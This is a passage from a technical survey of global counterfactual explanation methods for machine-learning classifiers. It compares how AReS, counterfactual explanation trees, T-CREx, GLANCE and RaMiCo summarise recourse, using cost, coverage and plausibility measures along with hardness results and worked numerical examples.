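Ley and colleagues accept that their unit costs are crude. Real costs depend on the person and can change over time, and modelling them accurately might require so much personal information that it would violate people's privacy. Cost figures are therefore most useful for comparing methods within one experiment, and are a poor guide to how much effort a person would need.

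### Stand-ins for interpretability

Researchers measure a summary's interpretability by counting its parts, because no formula measures whether a reader understands it. Rawal and Lakkaraju limit the number of rules (to 20 in their experiments), the number of conditions in the longest rule (7) and the number of subgroups (10). The earlier table has three if-then rules, for A, B and C, with at most two conditions each. GLANCE counts actions, with a limit of four in its main experiments, and Huang and colleagues count example graphs.

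Bewley and colleagues add two measures. Complexity is the number of finite bounds in a rule, which is roughly the number of phrases needed to state it. "Age above 25 and income between 30,000 and 50,000" has three. Consistency is the number of different rules that a method returns for a set of test inputs, divided by the number of inputs. Despite the name, a lower score is better. A method that returns 2 rules for 500 people scores 0.004. If it returned the same 2 rules for 1,000 people, the score would halve, so scores are comparable only between methods tested on the same data.

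The size of a rule summary depends on what is counted. For one census classifier, T-CREx found two rules for obtaining a high-income prediction, along with five descriptions of who should follow which. The summary's size is 2 if only the changes matter and 5 if a reader has to find the right one. Counts also don't measure how complicated each rule is, and four actions that each change six features are harder to take in than four that each change one. User studies are needed to find out whether people prefer shorter summaries.

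### Measures of plausibility

The most direct measure of plausibility is the estimated density of real data at the counterfactual. Densities shrink or grow rapidly with the number of features D, which makes raw values hard to compare between datasets. In *Unifying Perspectives*, Furman and colleagues therefore take the logarithm and divide by D:

bits per dimension = log₂ p(x′|y′) / D

A higher density means a more plausible counterfactual. The yes-or-no test for plausibility sets its threshold at the first quartile of the training data's densities, so a quarter of real cases would fail. PPCEF, the earlier method for single inputs, used the median, so half would fail. A counterfactual can therefore pass the first test but fail PPCEF's.

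The local outlier factor compares the density around x′ with the density around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means that the densities are similar, and a value well above 1 marks x′ as an outlier. A counterfactual can have a low density but a local outlier factor close to 1, for example if it lies in the middle of a small, thinly spread group of farmers with unusual finances.

Furman and colleagues also report a score from an isolation forest, which separates points by random splits and treats points that need few splits to isolate as outliers. Any of these scores can be averaged over the counterfactuals a summary produces, but the average may hide a few absurd ones.

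### Can one measure rank counterfactuals?

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, argues that there are no clear guidelines for using single measures to evaluate counterfactuals, beyond checking validity. Many methods optimise particular measures directly, so a high score may show only that a method achieved what it was designed to do. Papers that introduce a method generally show that it outperforms older ones on selected measures. Several of the measures conflict, and even very similar methods can recommend quite different changes.

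Stefanowski and colleagues propose running several good methods and pooling their counterfactuals. They keep the non-dominated ones, known as the Pareto front, as P2CE does with its own candidates. If too many remain, they choose the one closest to an ideal point, an imaginary counterfactual with the best value found on every measure. In their experiments, the chosen counterfactuals were competitive with those of the best single methods.

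Filtering by dominance avoids declaring one measure the most important, but it keeps any candidate that is best on a single measure, however bad it is on the rest. The same is true of global summaries. GLANCE's summary did not dominate the AReS summary that helped 6% of people, because the AReS summary had a lower cost.

Using the ideal point spares users from stating their preferences, but the choice of counterfactual can then depend on the units of the measures. Suppose one counterfactual has a cost of 2 and changes three features, and another has a cost of 5 and changes one. The ideal point combines the lower cost, 2, with the smaller number of changes, 1, so the first counterfactual is 2 units away from it and the second is 3. If the bins were twice as wide, the costs would be 1 and 2.5, and the second would be closer. Rescaling every measure to a common range removes the dependence on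 bin width, but it still fixes how much extra cost is worth one fewer change.

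## What is lost when many inputs share one explanation?

If A, B and C each make the smallest change that gets them accepted, A and B each change by 1 point and C changes by 4, an average of 2. No shared explanation that gets all three accepted can have a lower average, because nobody can be accepted with less than their own smallest change. Sharing an explanation can therefore only increase the average change or leave people out.

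With a single fixed action, the loss depends on how many applicants the action has to help. Adding one point to one score can help one of them, and adding one point to both scores helps A and B. Helping all three takes at least 5 points in total. Raising income by 4 is enough for A and C, but B then needs one more point of either income or savings. Including C therefore raises the total from 2 points to 5, and A and B have to make the larger change too.

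Allowing more actions quickly lowers the average cost of getting everyone accepted.

| Summary | Cost to A, B and C | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One action: +5 income | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| One direction: income only, individual amounts | 1, 5, 4 | 3.33 |
| Two actions: +1 on both scores; +4 income | 2, 2, 4 | 2.67 |
| Three actions: +1 income; +1 savings; +4 income | 1, 1, 4 | 2 |
| Local counterfactuals | 1, 1, 4 | 2 |

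Two well-chosen actions remove most of the extra cost, and a third removes the rest. The income-only direction has a lower average cost than one fixed action but a higher one than two. No other single direction has a lower average cost, although savings alone has the same one.

The size of a fixed action also depends on whoever is furthest from acceptance, which is why Wielopolski and colleagues let each input move its own distance along a shared vector. Suppose a fourth applicant, D, scores 0 for both income and savings and so needs 6 points of either. A fixed action that works for all four must add 6 points, so A, B and C each have to gain one more point than they did before D was included. If the applicants share only a direction, D gains 6 points and the others gain the same number as before.

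As with a single action, the best pair may include a change that is not the smallest for any applicant. The best pair drawn from the applicants' own smallest changes has an average cost of 3, while the lower-cost pair in the table includes adding a point to both scores. A method that looks for shared actions therefore has to consider more than each applicant's smallest change.

### Choosing at most s actions

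Kavouras and colleagues state the task as an optimisation problem with two objectives and a limit on size:

maximise effectiveness(S) and minimise average cost(S), subject to size(S) ≤ s

They use "effectiveness" to mean coverage. With two objectives, there is usually a list of sets that no other set dominates, rather than a single best set. For the three applicants, the list changes with s.

| Limit | Best available combinations of coverage and average cost |
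|---|---|
| s = 1 | 33% at 1; 67% at 2; 100% at 5 |
| s = 2 | 67% at 1; 100% at 2.67 |
| s = 3 | 67% at 1; 100% at 2 |

Counterfactual explanation trees combine cost and failure into one score, using a weight γ that the user sets. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) also assigns actions with decision trees, but treats average cost and the share of failed changes as separate objectives, so someone still has to pick from the resulting list of trees. *GALACTIC* (2026), which explains clusters of time series, avoids a hand-set weight by minimizing the length of the summary plus the length needed to describe the data given that summary. The summary therefore includes another change only if it increases coverage enough to offset the length it adds.

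GLANCE prioritizes coverage over cost. Kavouras and colleagues say that it might choose an action that works for everyone at an average cost of 2.3 over one that works for 98% of people at a cost of 1. For 100 people, this choice raises the total cost from 98 to 230 and gets two more people accepted. The researchers defend it by arguing that costs depend on the domain and that people can often pick a lower-cost action from the final set.

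Finding the best set of actions is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, a known NP-hard problem in which one chooses k subsets from a collection to cover as many elements as possible. Kavouras and colleagues turn each element into an affected input and each subset into an action that works for exactly the inputs in that subset. If costs are ignored, choosing the set of s actions with the highest effectiveness is then the same as choosing the k subsets that cover the most elements. A fast method for finding the best set of actions would therefore also solve the maximum coverage problem.

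Coverage on its own is fairly easy to approximate because it has diminishing returns. Adding one point to both scores covers two applicants if it is the first action in the set, but only one more, B, if "+4 income" is already there. For objectives like this, a greedy algorithm that keeps adding the action with the largest gain always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

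Average cost can rise or fall as actions are added, because a new action can either lower the cost for people already covered or bring in new people at a higher cost. Suppose the set starts with the single action "+1 income and +1 savings", which covers A and B at an average cost of 2. Adding "+4 income" brings in C and raises the average to 2.67. Adding "+1 income" then lowers it to 2.33, and adding "+1 savings" lowers it to 2. An algorithm that stopped as soon as the average rose would never cover C.

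The hardness result matters less for very small summaries. GLANCE's main experiments allow four actions, and a computer can check every set of four drawn from 100 candidates, about 3.9 million in all. With 1,000 candidates, there are about 41 billion sets. The more basic difficulty is that the real set of possible actions may be infinite, so the candidates may not include the right action.

### Is a single counterfactual any easier?

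A single counterfactual can also be hard to find, but for a different reason. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results for different kinds of classifier. Finding the closest counterfactual takes polynomial time for a single decision tree, for a perceptron (which draws one flat boundary), and for a monotonic classifier such as the lender in the example, where a higher score never hurts. The problem is NP-complete for neural networks with the common ReLU activation and NP-hard for sums of many trees. For classifiers that copy the label of the nearest known cases, it is NP-complete with yes-or-no features but takes polynomial time with continuous features and straight-line distance.

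Artelt and colleagues also prove that even approximating the best value of the 2017 objective is hard in the worst case. Unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for ReLU networks with only one hidden layer, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour models. An earlier result for ReLU networks ruled out only factors up to roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons.

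In these results, the difficulty comes from the shape of the classifier. Sharing explanations adds a difficulty that remains even when the classifier is trivial. The GLANCE proof assumes a table of which actions work for which inputs. Finding the best action for one person then means reading one row, but choosing the best s actions for everybody is still NP-hard. However, greedy selection has an approximation guarantee for coverage, while single counterfactuals of neural networks have no such guarantee, and even an exponentially bad approximation can be intractable.

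These results all describe the worst case, and problems in practice are often easier. Parmentier and Vidal's solver finds provably closest counterfactuals for ensembles of hundreds of trees in seconds, although the general problem is NP-hard. Artelt and colleagues prove their new results only for yes-or-no inputs and describe continuous features as largely unexplored. Where the best counterfactual is too hard to compute, they suggest looking for one with reasonable properties instead. Their survey lists only one result for global counterfactuals, an NP-hardness proof for graph neural networks.

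### How many rules or actions are enough?

Each entry added to a summary should increase its coverage by less than the one before. Rawal and Lakkaraju found this for AReS, whose recourse accuracy levelled off at about 10 to 15 rules. After such a plateau, further rules from the same search add little, but some people may still have no rule that works for them.

When Kavouras and colleagues limited every method to four actions, the faster version of AReS covered between 6% and 75% of affected people, depending on the data and the classifier. The limit may explain some of the missing coverage, because it is well below the point where AReS stops improving.

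### One direction or 67 actions?

Wielopolski and colleagues count shared vectors, so a GLOBE-CE direction has a size of 1, but Kavouras and colleagues counted end points and got 67 actions on COMPAS. A direction can be counted as one explanation on the grounds that a single sentence can describe it, such as "everyone raises income, by between 1 and 5 points". But each person still has to look up the right amount, so a direction combines a shared explanation with a local one for each person.

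Kavouras and colleagues also argue that the end points along a direction make a poor set of actions. For A, B and C, the end points are 1, 4 and 5 points of income, with an average cost of 3.33. A set of three freely chosen actions has the same coverage but an average cost of 2.

The gap can widen when a limit on the explanation's size forces people to round up to the next permitted amount. With only two amounts of income, the best choice is 1 and 5. C's cost is then 5 instead of 4, and the average rises to 3.67, compared with 2.67 for two free actions. On COMPAS, cutting GLOBE-CE from 67 actions to three sharply reduced its coverage and raised its average cost. The 2024 version of the paper by Kavouras and colleagues gives figures without a limit, and the 2026 version gives newer figures for a limit of four. Each entry below shows coverage and average cost.

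| Data and classifier | GLOBE-CE, no limit | GLOBE-CE, at most 4 | GLANCE, at most 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, boosted trees | 92% at 1.2 (43 actions) | 87% at 4.7 | 99.5% at 3.0 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 100% at 1.1 (186 actions) | 100% at 2.8 | 100% at 2.3 |
| Census income, boosted trees | 94% at 4.3 (47 actions) | 83% at 22.8 | 99.9% at 4.9 |
| Home equity credit, logistic regression | 100% at 0.4 (513 actions) | 99.9% at 0.7 | 100% at 1.6 |

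The numbers of actions are averages over five splits of the data, so the first row has 43 instead of 67. In the first three rows, limiting the number of actions at least doubles GLOBE-CE's cost, and GLANCE does better with the same number. In the last row, GLOBE-CE performs almost as well with four actions as with 513, and its cost is less than half of GLANCE's.

The classifier probably explains this exception. Logistic regression has a flat decision boundary, so people who can freely change the same features have the same best direction of change and differ only in how far they must move. A few distances along that direction can then work for nearly everyone. With boosted trees, the boundary has many corners, and the best direction varies from person to person.

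Kavouras and colleagues' way of counting is right for a printed list, where each amount needs its own entry, but not for a lender that can tell each applicant their own amount.

### Distance and plausibility at three levels

Wielopolski and colleagues compared global, group and local methods on six datasets with between 2 and 64 features, using a neural network and logistic regression as classifiers. Two of their baselines, the 2017 local method and GLOBE-CE, give the cleanest measure of what is lost when inputs share an explanation, because neither aims for plausibility. The table shows the average straight-line distance from an input to its counterfactual. It leaves out the sixth dataset, images of handwritten digits, because GLOBE-CE never changed a prediction there.

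| Dataset (features) | Neural network: local, one direction | Logistic regression: local, one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Blobs, artificial (2) | 0.23, 0.25 | 0.32, 0.29 |
| Moons, artificial (2) | 0.16, 0.30 | 0.28, 0.28 |
| Law school (3) | 0.16, 0.22 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| Wine (13) | 0.43, 0.73 | 0.41, 0.73 |
| Home equity credit (23) | 0.16, 0.52 | 0.15, 0.32 |

With the neural network, a shared direction is always longer than the local counterfactuals, from slightly longer on Blobs to more than three times as long on the home equity data. With logistic regression, it is at most as long as the local ones on the three small datasets, as one would expect with flat decision boundaries.

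On Blobs with logistic regression, the local counterfactuals are even farther from the inputs than those found along the shared direction. The closest local counterfactuals cannot be farther, because the point where an input stops along the shared direction is itself a possible local counterfactual. The local search must have missed closer points or gone further past the boundary than it needed to. The difference is small compared with the variation between splits, but it shows that these distances depend on how well each method searches as well as on the effect of sharing a direction. Similarly, on the home equity data with logistic regression, a well-chosen direction could match the local counterfactuals if people could change every feature freely, so GLOBE-CE's doubled distance probably comes mostly from how it chooses directions.

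A fixed action loses more than a shared direction. On the law school data with the neural network, GLANCE with a single action had an average distance of 0.45, about twice that of the shared direction, and worked for 97% of inputs. As with A, B and C, local explanations had the shortest distances, followed by one direction and then one fixed action. The single action worked for only 57% of inputs on Wine and 68% on Moons.

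Wielopolski and colleagues' own method can run at all three levels and penalises implausible counterfactuals. These are its results with the neural network. A counterfactual is "plausible" if it passes the density test described earlier.

| Dataset | Vectors in group version | Distance: global, group, local | Plausible: global, group, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 1.6 | 0.48, 0.46, 0.39 | 92%, 78%, 100% |
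| Moons | 10.8 | 0.45, 0.46, 0.30 | 63%, 92%, 100% |
| Law school | 4.4 | 0.38, 0.36, 0.32 | 79%, 74%, 100% |
| Wine | 1.0 | 0.73, 0.81, 0.69 | 95%, 72%, 100% |
| Home equity credit | 16.8 | 0.36, 0.48, 0.47 | 46%, 7%, 100% |
| Digits | 2.8 | 17.1, 16.4, 11.4 | 72%, 36%, 100% |

The local version always moves inputs to plausible regions, while a single shared vector leaves 5% to 54% of them in implausible ones. Coverage and cost figures don't show this loss. On the home equity data, the local counterfactuals are farther from the inputs than the global ones (0.47 versus 0.36). This can happen even with a perfect search, because the method accepts extra distance in exchange for plausibility.

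On five of the six datasets, the group counterfactuals are less plausible than the global ones, although one would expect them to fall between the global and local ones. On the home equity data, about 17 vectors produced counterfactuals that were both farther from the original inputs and less plausible than those from one vector. On Wine, the group version ended up with a single vector in every run, which makes it effectively a global explanation, yet it still did worse than the global version. The optimisation, rather than grouping itself, is probably the cause, because it has to sort inputs into groups while it searches for the vectors.

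A separate test with logistic regression on the home equity data varied the number of groups. Going from 2 groups to 10 raised the share of plausible counterfactuals from 51% to 65% but didn't make them closer, as the average distance stayed between 0.37 and 0.40. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main results for the same data and classifier, which give a plausible share of only 7% with about 17 groups. However, the main tables show identical group results for the neural network and logistic regression, including the running times on nearly every dataset, so one set may be a copying error.

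In the CEL benchmark, Furman and colleagues use the term "validity collapse" for global methods' failure to work for most inputs. They blame the attempt to find a single rule for the whole population, and they report that group methods reduce the problem. Their example is AReS, which changed only 28% of predictions when Wielopolski and colleagues tested it on the home equity data with the neural network. But AReS can return many rules for different subgroups, and GLOBE-CE changed every prediction on the same data and classifier using one direction. A low score for AReS is therefore weak evidence about how much validity is lost when inputs share an explanation.

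## How are global counterfactuals written as rules?

A rule states who should make a change and what the change is, so people can check whether it applies to them. Good rules are hard to find because the number of possible conditions grows quickly with the number of features. AReS was the first method designed to find such rules for a whole population. Later methods mostly try to fix its slow search, its overlapping rules or its reliance on dividing numerical features into bins.

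### The AReS triple

Rawal and Lakkaraju build a summary from triples (q, c, c′). The condition q selects a subgroup, c describes the current state of some of its members, and c′ describes the state they should reach. Both c and c′ must mention the same features, and at least one of them has to change. One triple for a neural network trained on German credit data was:

- **q:** the applicant is male and not a foreign worker
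- **c:** he has missed payments and has critical loans
- **c′:** he has missed payments and has no critical loans

The rule for these men is to clear their critical loans, and their record of missed payments can stay as it is. In the same summary, the rule for unmarried women who don't own a house is to marry and own one. AReS can produce such advice because it treats marriage as another feature with a cost.

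An AReS rule sets a target value instead of an amount to add. For the lender in the earlier examples, the rule "if income is at most 5, then income is 6" would get all three applicants accepted. A's income would rise by 1 point, B's by 5 and C's by 4, as with a shared income direction. A single rule can therefore require less change on average than a single fixed action.

If a person meets the conditions of several rules, AReS uses the one with the highest success rate in the data. A person who meets none gets no advice.

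### How AReS chooses its rules

AReS lists possible conditions using apriori, a standard algorithm for finding combinations of values that often occur together, and takes its conditions from that list. Apriori starts with single values, such as "owns a house", and keeps those that appear in at least a chosen share of the rows. It then extends only the combinations that are common enough, since adding a condition never makes a combination more common. Rawal and Lakkaraju set the minimum share at 1%. If users choose the groups, q can include only the features they specify.

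From the possible triples, AReS looks for the set of rules that maximises

λ₁ · (U₁ − incorrect) + λ₂ · cover + λ₃ · (U₃ − feature cost) + λ₄ · (U₄ − feature change)

"Incorrect" and "cover" are the counts of incorrect recourses and covered people from the earlier comparison of measures. "Feature cost" adds up the Bradley-Terry difficulties of the features that the rules change, and "feature change" adds up the sizes of the changes in bins or categories. The constants U₁, U₃ and U₄ are upper bounds that keep every term from going negative. The search must also stay within the limits on rules, conditions and subgroups.

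The weights λ have no natural values, so Rawal and Lakkaraju tune them on 5% of the data. They start each weight at 100 and lower it until the summary breaks one of three requirements. The rules must apply to at least 95% of people, no more than 2% may meet several rules, and the advice may fail for no more than 15% of affected people. A user who wants a different balance would probably find these percentages easier to adjust than the weights.

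### What the guarantee promises

Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so AReS uses approximate local search. It starts from the best single triple and then adds, removes or exchanges triples as long as the score improves. The objective has diminishing returns, like the coverage objective discussed earlier, but adding a rule can also lower the score by introducing failures or costs. For objectives of this kind, Rawal and Lakkaraju cite a guarantee that the search reaches at least

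1 / (k + 2 + 1/k + δ)

of the best possible score, where k is the number of limits and δ is a small positive number. AReS has three limits, so the guaranteed share is just under 19%.

This is weaker than it sounds, because an empty summary would usually meet it. U₁ is the number of affected people, N, times the maximum number of rules, so it equals 20N in the experiments. A summary with no rules makes no mistakes and recommends no changes, so it gets the full 20N along with all of U₃ and U₄. Any summary can add at most N to this, by covering everyone. With equal weights, an empty summary therefore scores at least 20/21, or about 95%, of the maximum.

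The guarantee also assumes that each limit is a matroid. If two sets of rules are within such a limit and one is smaller, the smaller set can always gain a new rule from the larger one without exceeding the limit. The limit on subgroups doesn't have this property. Suppose the limit is one subgroup, the smaller set has one rule for men, and the larger set has two rules for women. Adding either of the women's rules to the smaller set would create a second subgroup. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to AReS as described.

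A further theorem bounds the share of affected people who get incorrect advice at 1 − ρ if everyone has some recourse, where ρ is the guaranteed share of the best score. With ρ at 19%, up to 81% of affected people could get incorrect advice. The proof also applies only when there is one rule and coverage and cost have no weight.

The case for AReS therefore depends on experiments, such as the one in which its success rate levelled off at 10 to 15 rules. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that the approximate search or a poor choice of weights can produce spurious recourses. They advise running AReS several times with different settings and showing each rule with its success rate.

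### Local counterfactuals as a special case

Rawal and Lakkaraju also prove that the AReS objective includes several earlier objectives for local counterfactuals as special cases. To explain A alone, for example, one would allow a single rule, make q and c together state A's full record (income 5, savings 1), and let c′ be any possible record. Setting the weights for coverage and feature cost to zero leaves only whether the change works and how large it is, which are the two parts of Wachter and colleagues' 2017 objective.

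The proof requires every feature to have finitely many possible values. It also treats the classifier's output as 0 or 1, so the squared difference in the 2017 objective equals the number of failures. Wachter and colleagues searched by following the slope of a continuous score, but a 0-or-1 output has no such slope to follow.

The theorem concerns what the objective can express, but an ordinary run of AReS would rarely find these local counterfactuals. In the German credit experiment, Rawal and Lakkaraju built the rules from about 500 applicants, so a minimum share of 1% keeps only combinations shared by at least five people. One person's full record would normally be too rare to be included.

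### Slow searches and the Fast AReS repair

AReS combines three conditions in each triple, so a list of n candidates gives up to n³ combinations to check, or up to a billion for a list of 1,000. Ley and colleagues found that AReS needs a very low apriori threshold to perform well, which makes the list long. Numerical features make this worse because AReS has to bin them first. With few bins, the recommended changes are unrealistic, and with many bins, apriori takes too long.

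Their repair, which later papers call Fast AReS, speeds up each stage of the search:

- **Generating triples:** Because c and c′ must mention the same features, a candidate is useless as either one if no other candidate has the same combination of features. Removing such candidates leaves the set of triples unchanged but saves most of the checks. An alternative is to choose q and c first and then run apriori again, on c's features only, to find suitable values for c′. This produces different triples and works much better for numerical features.
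- **Evaluating triples:** The program tests a fixed number of triples instead of all of them. It can also discard any that don't help additional people.
- **Selecting the summary:** The program sorts the remaining triples by success rate and passes only the best ones to the local search.

Testing a fraction of the triples works because most of them are redundant. On German credit data, a threshold of 22% produced 119,708 triples in 40 seconds. Testing them all took 300 seconds, and together they could get 84% of affected people accepted, but the triples tested in the first 5 seconds achieved the same percentage. Raising the threshold until apriori produced only as many triples as were tested in those 5 seconds lowered the figure to 27%. Generating many triples and testing some of them is therefore better than generating few.

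Within five minutes, Fast AReS reached success rates that took the original AReS 45 minutes on German credit data and more than 18 hours on home equity data. Ley and colleagues used their own implementation of AReS for the comparison, which they describe as far from the most efficient possible. They also set the cost weights to zero and measured success on the data used to build the rules. The experiment is good evidence of a large speed-up, but it doesn't show that the faster search finds low-cost rules or that its rules work for new applicants.

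Ley and colleagues think the effort spent on the formal guarantee is largely misdirected, because a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow with so many triples. They found that the exchanges and repeated runs the guarantee requires improved the results very little, so they dropped these steps from both versions.

### Counterfactual explanation trees

AReS's rules can overlap even with a faster search. Kanamori and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to reduce the risk of employees leaving. Two employees are over 35 and work in sales. The company gives one a raise and transfers the other to human resources. "Over 35 and in sales" can't be the reason for the transfer, because it also applies to the employee who got the raise.

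A counterfactual explanation tree avoids this by using a series of questions about each employee's features to assign them to one leaf, and each leaf has one action. Kanamori and colleagues call the tree transparent because it shows how every action was chosen, and consistent because each person gets exactly one action and one reason. Even so, two similar employees on either side of a threshold can get very different actions.

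The tree scores an action a for a person x by its "invalidity":

i(a | x) = cost(a | x) + γ · loss(f(x + a), y*)

where f is the classifier, y* is the desired prediction and γ sets how much a failure counts. The search then looks for the tree h that minimises

average of i(h(x) | x) over all x + λ · (number of leaves)

For A, B and C, suppose γ is 10, so that it is worth getting everyone accepted. The best trees of each size are:

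| Leaves | Who does what | Average cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone: +5 income | 5 | 5 + λ |
| 2 | Income at least 5: +1 income; everyone else: +4 savings | 3 | 3 + 2λ |
| 3 | Income at least 5: +1 income; savings at least 5: +1 savings; everyone else: +4 income | 2 | 2 + 3λ |

Three leaves are best if λ is below 1, two if it is between 1 and 2, and one if it is higher. Two freely chosen actions had an average cost of 2.67, because A and B could share one action and C could take the other. A two-leaf tree can't group them this way because C's income and savings both lie between A's and B's, so no single threshold separates C from the other two. Using just one question to decide who takes which action therefore adds 0.33 to the average cost.

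Kanamori and colleagues prove that the best tree has at most (γ + λ)/λ leaves. A one-leaf tree that recommends no change incurs no penalty for changing features and at worst fails for everyone, so its score is at most γ + λ. A tree with more leaves than the bound would exceed that score through its leaf penalty alone. With γ = 10 and λ = 1, the limit is 11 leaves.

The search alternates between dividing people into groups and finding one effective action for each group. To change the groups, it randomly inserts, deletes or replaces a question in the tree. For each leaf, a mixed-integer program then finds the action with the best average score across the people in it.

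In one example, a tree first split employees by whether they had been in their current role for at least a year, then by whether they worked overtime. In one of its four leaves, the action was to end overtime and increase the percentage pay rise by one point, which worked for 96.9% of employees there. In another, it was to end overtime and raise monthly income by 2,276, which worked for 75%. Readers can see from each leaf's success rate where the summary is weak.

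In repeated tests on the same attrition data, the trees had a lower average cost than AReS for employees not used to build them (0.38 versus 0.45), but they failed slightly more often (for 32% of employees versus 30%). Both differences are small relative to the variation between runs, so the trees' main advantage is that their reasons can't conflict.

Trees may use binned features too. The documented default settings for *CET*, a third-party implementation, divide features into five bins to form the tree's questions and limit the tree to three levels, or eight leaves. Kanamori and colleagues leave two tasks for future work: scaling the search to larger problems and modelling how one person's action affects others. Such effects were part of their reason for assigning actions jointly, since raising one employee's salary may mean changing the pay system for everyone.

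### T-CREx: rules and the regions where they are best

T-CREx also uses decision trees, but it learns the thresholds from the classifier's behaviour instead of binning features in advance. Bewley and colleagues call each target region a rule, and they call a description of the people for whom that rule is best a metarule. The method has seven steps:

1. **Grow a surrogate.** Train a decision tree, or several, to imitate the classifier. Every leaf must contain at least a share ρ of the data, usually 2%. Each leaf and each branching point corresponds to a box-shaped region, and all of these regions are candidate rules.
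2. **Keep the valid rules.** Keep a region if the classifier gives the desired prediction for at least a share τ of the cases in it, for example 90%. Drop any region that lies inside another valid one.
3. **Draw a grid.** Extend the boundaries of the remaining regions across the whole space, dividing it into cells.
4. **Find the best rule for each cell.** Take any point in the cell and choose the rule that requires the fewest features to change. If there is a tie, choose the region with more past cases.
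5. **Merge cells.** Train a second decision tree to predict the best rule for each cell, using only the existing boundaries as thresholds. Its leaves are the metarules.
6. **Read the global summary.** The rules and metarules together show which changes are recommended for whom.
7. **Look up individuals.** Follow the second tree to the leaf for a given person and return its rule.

Step 4 needs only one point per cell because everyone in a cell is on the same side of every boundary. They all have to change the same features to reach a given region, so the same rule is best for all of them. In Bewley and colleagues' two-feature illustration, the surrogate has 37 leaves and produces 73 candidate regions, and step 2 keeps four of them. The boundaries of those four make 15 cells, which the second tree merges into seven metarules.

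This shortcut works only if the size of each change doesn't matter. For the lender in the earlier examples, a surrogate tree might find two regions, one with income of at least 6 and the other with income below 6 and savings of at least 6. A, B and C could each reach either region by changing one feature, so T-CREx would send all three to whichever region contains more past cases. If that is the income region, B has to gain 5 points of income when 1 point of savings would have been enough. Bewley and colleagues left distance out deliberately because it varies continuously from person to person. If they included it, they could no longer guarantee that one rule is best throughout a box-shaped metarule.

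### One structure for a population and a person

For the census classifier mentioned earlier, which Bewley and colleagues trained on the Adult dataset, the global summary is a tree made up of two rules and five metarules. The tree divides people by age and working hours.

A local explanation is one path through the same tree. For example, the classifier predicts a low income for an unmarried 45-year-old who has no degree and works 35 hours a week. The path for this person gives the rule that they would probably get a high-income prediction if they were married and had at least a bachelor's degree. This holds only if their age stays between 40 and 51 and they still work no more than 40 hours a week.

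At 55, the same person would reach a different leaf. They would still need to be married and have a degree, but would also need to work at least 41 hours a week. Bewley and colleagues call this a metacounterfactual, meaning a change to the input that changes the recommended counterfactual. This helps anyone whose plan takes several years, because the tree shows at what age the advice will change, which a single counterfactual does not.

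### How T-CREx performed in its own tests

Bewley and colleagues compared T-CREx with AReS and with two methods that find rules for one input at a time, LORE and RF-OCSE. They used nine datasets and explained a boosted-tree classifier. They ran T-CREx with a single surrogate tree and two accuracy thresholds, 90% and 99%.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the target region | The 99% version was best on 8 of 9 datasets |
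| Share of past cases in the region | The 90% version was best on all 9 |
| Fewest features to change | The 90% version was best on 5 |
| Fewest phrases needed to state a rule | The 90% version was best on 7 |
| Fewest different rules for the test inputs | T-CREx was best on 8 |
| Distance to the region | Both versions beat AReS and LORE on 7 |

The methods differed most in speed. T-CREx took less than five seconds in total to explain every test input in every split of all nine datasets. AReS took about a minute per input on the home equity data.

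The distance result is the most surprising, because T-CREx isn't designed to keep changes small. Bewley and colleagues suggest that favouring regions with many past cases produces large regions, which tend to be closer to any given person. T-CREx optimises or sets a minimum for most of the other measures, so its good results on them are less informative. The test used a third-party implementation of AReS limited to eight rules, compared with 20 in the original experiments. Accuracy here refers to past cases already in a region, not to people who move into it.

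Raising the accuracy threshold makes the regions smaller, so they contain fewer past cases, require changes to more features and have longer descriptions. Using more surrogate trees provides more candidate regions but didn't reliably improve accuracy. It also led to more varied advice and longer runtimes, and Bewley and colleagues recommend starting with one tree.

### Where T-CREx can fail

T-CREx has no way to rule out changes that people can't make. On a diabetes dataset, Bewley and colleagues found that the best rule for 12 of 23 test patients required a glucose level of at most 139.5 and an age of at most 30.5. Seven of the 12 were older than that, and six of those seven already had low enough glucose, so they could satisfy the rule only by becoming younger. The rule is useful to a developer who wants to know how the classifier uses age, but it doesn't give those patients recourse. Bewley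 and colleagues believe they could add actionability constraints without major changes to the method.

The grid can also become very large. With M rules left after step 2 and D features, it can have up to (2M + 1)^D cells. Four rules give at most 81 cells with two features, but almost 3.5 billion with ten. Real grids are usually much smaller because many rules share boundaries or leave features unrestricted. T-CREx handled the home equity data with all 23 features. But Bewley and colleagues had to stop the program whenever a grid exceeded 100,000 cells, which happened more often with several surrogate trees. On three of the nine datasets, some settings produced no valid rule, most often when the accuracy threshold was high.

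### RaMiCo's single-feature rules

Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues (2025), in *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification*, introduce RaMiCo, a more recent method that starts from pairs of real cases in different classes instead of a surrogate tree. It copies one feature value at a time from the second case to the first and records each swap that changes the prediction. It then averages the recorded swaps for each feature and pair of classes. For example, if the prediction changed when age went from 30 to 35, from 32 to 38 and from 28 to 33, the global rule is that raising age from about 30 to about 35.3 changes the class. Each rule also has a standard deviation, which shows how much the swaps varied, and a plausibility score from an isolation forest.

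RaMiCo picks its pairs in three ways: close to the decision boundary, from typical members of each class, and at random. It combines all three because each way produced many rules that the others did not. On the Adult data, for example, 73.1% of the rules from random pairs did not appear among those from pairs near the boundary.

To explain one person's prediction, RaMiCo finds the recorded swaps whose starting cases are most similar to that person and averages only those. The local explanation can therefore differ from the global rules, although both come from the same records. T-CREx instead gives each person one of its global rules unchanged.

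Averaging makes the rules short but less reliable. Changing the value from 32 to 38 changed the prediction for one case, but the averaged value of 35.3 might not. RaMiCo doesn't rerun the classifier to check. Gagliardi and colleagues recommend splitting a rule when its standard deviation is too high.

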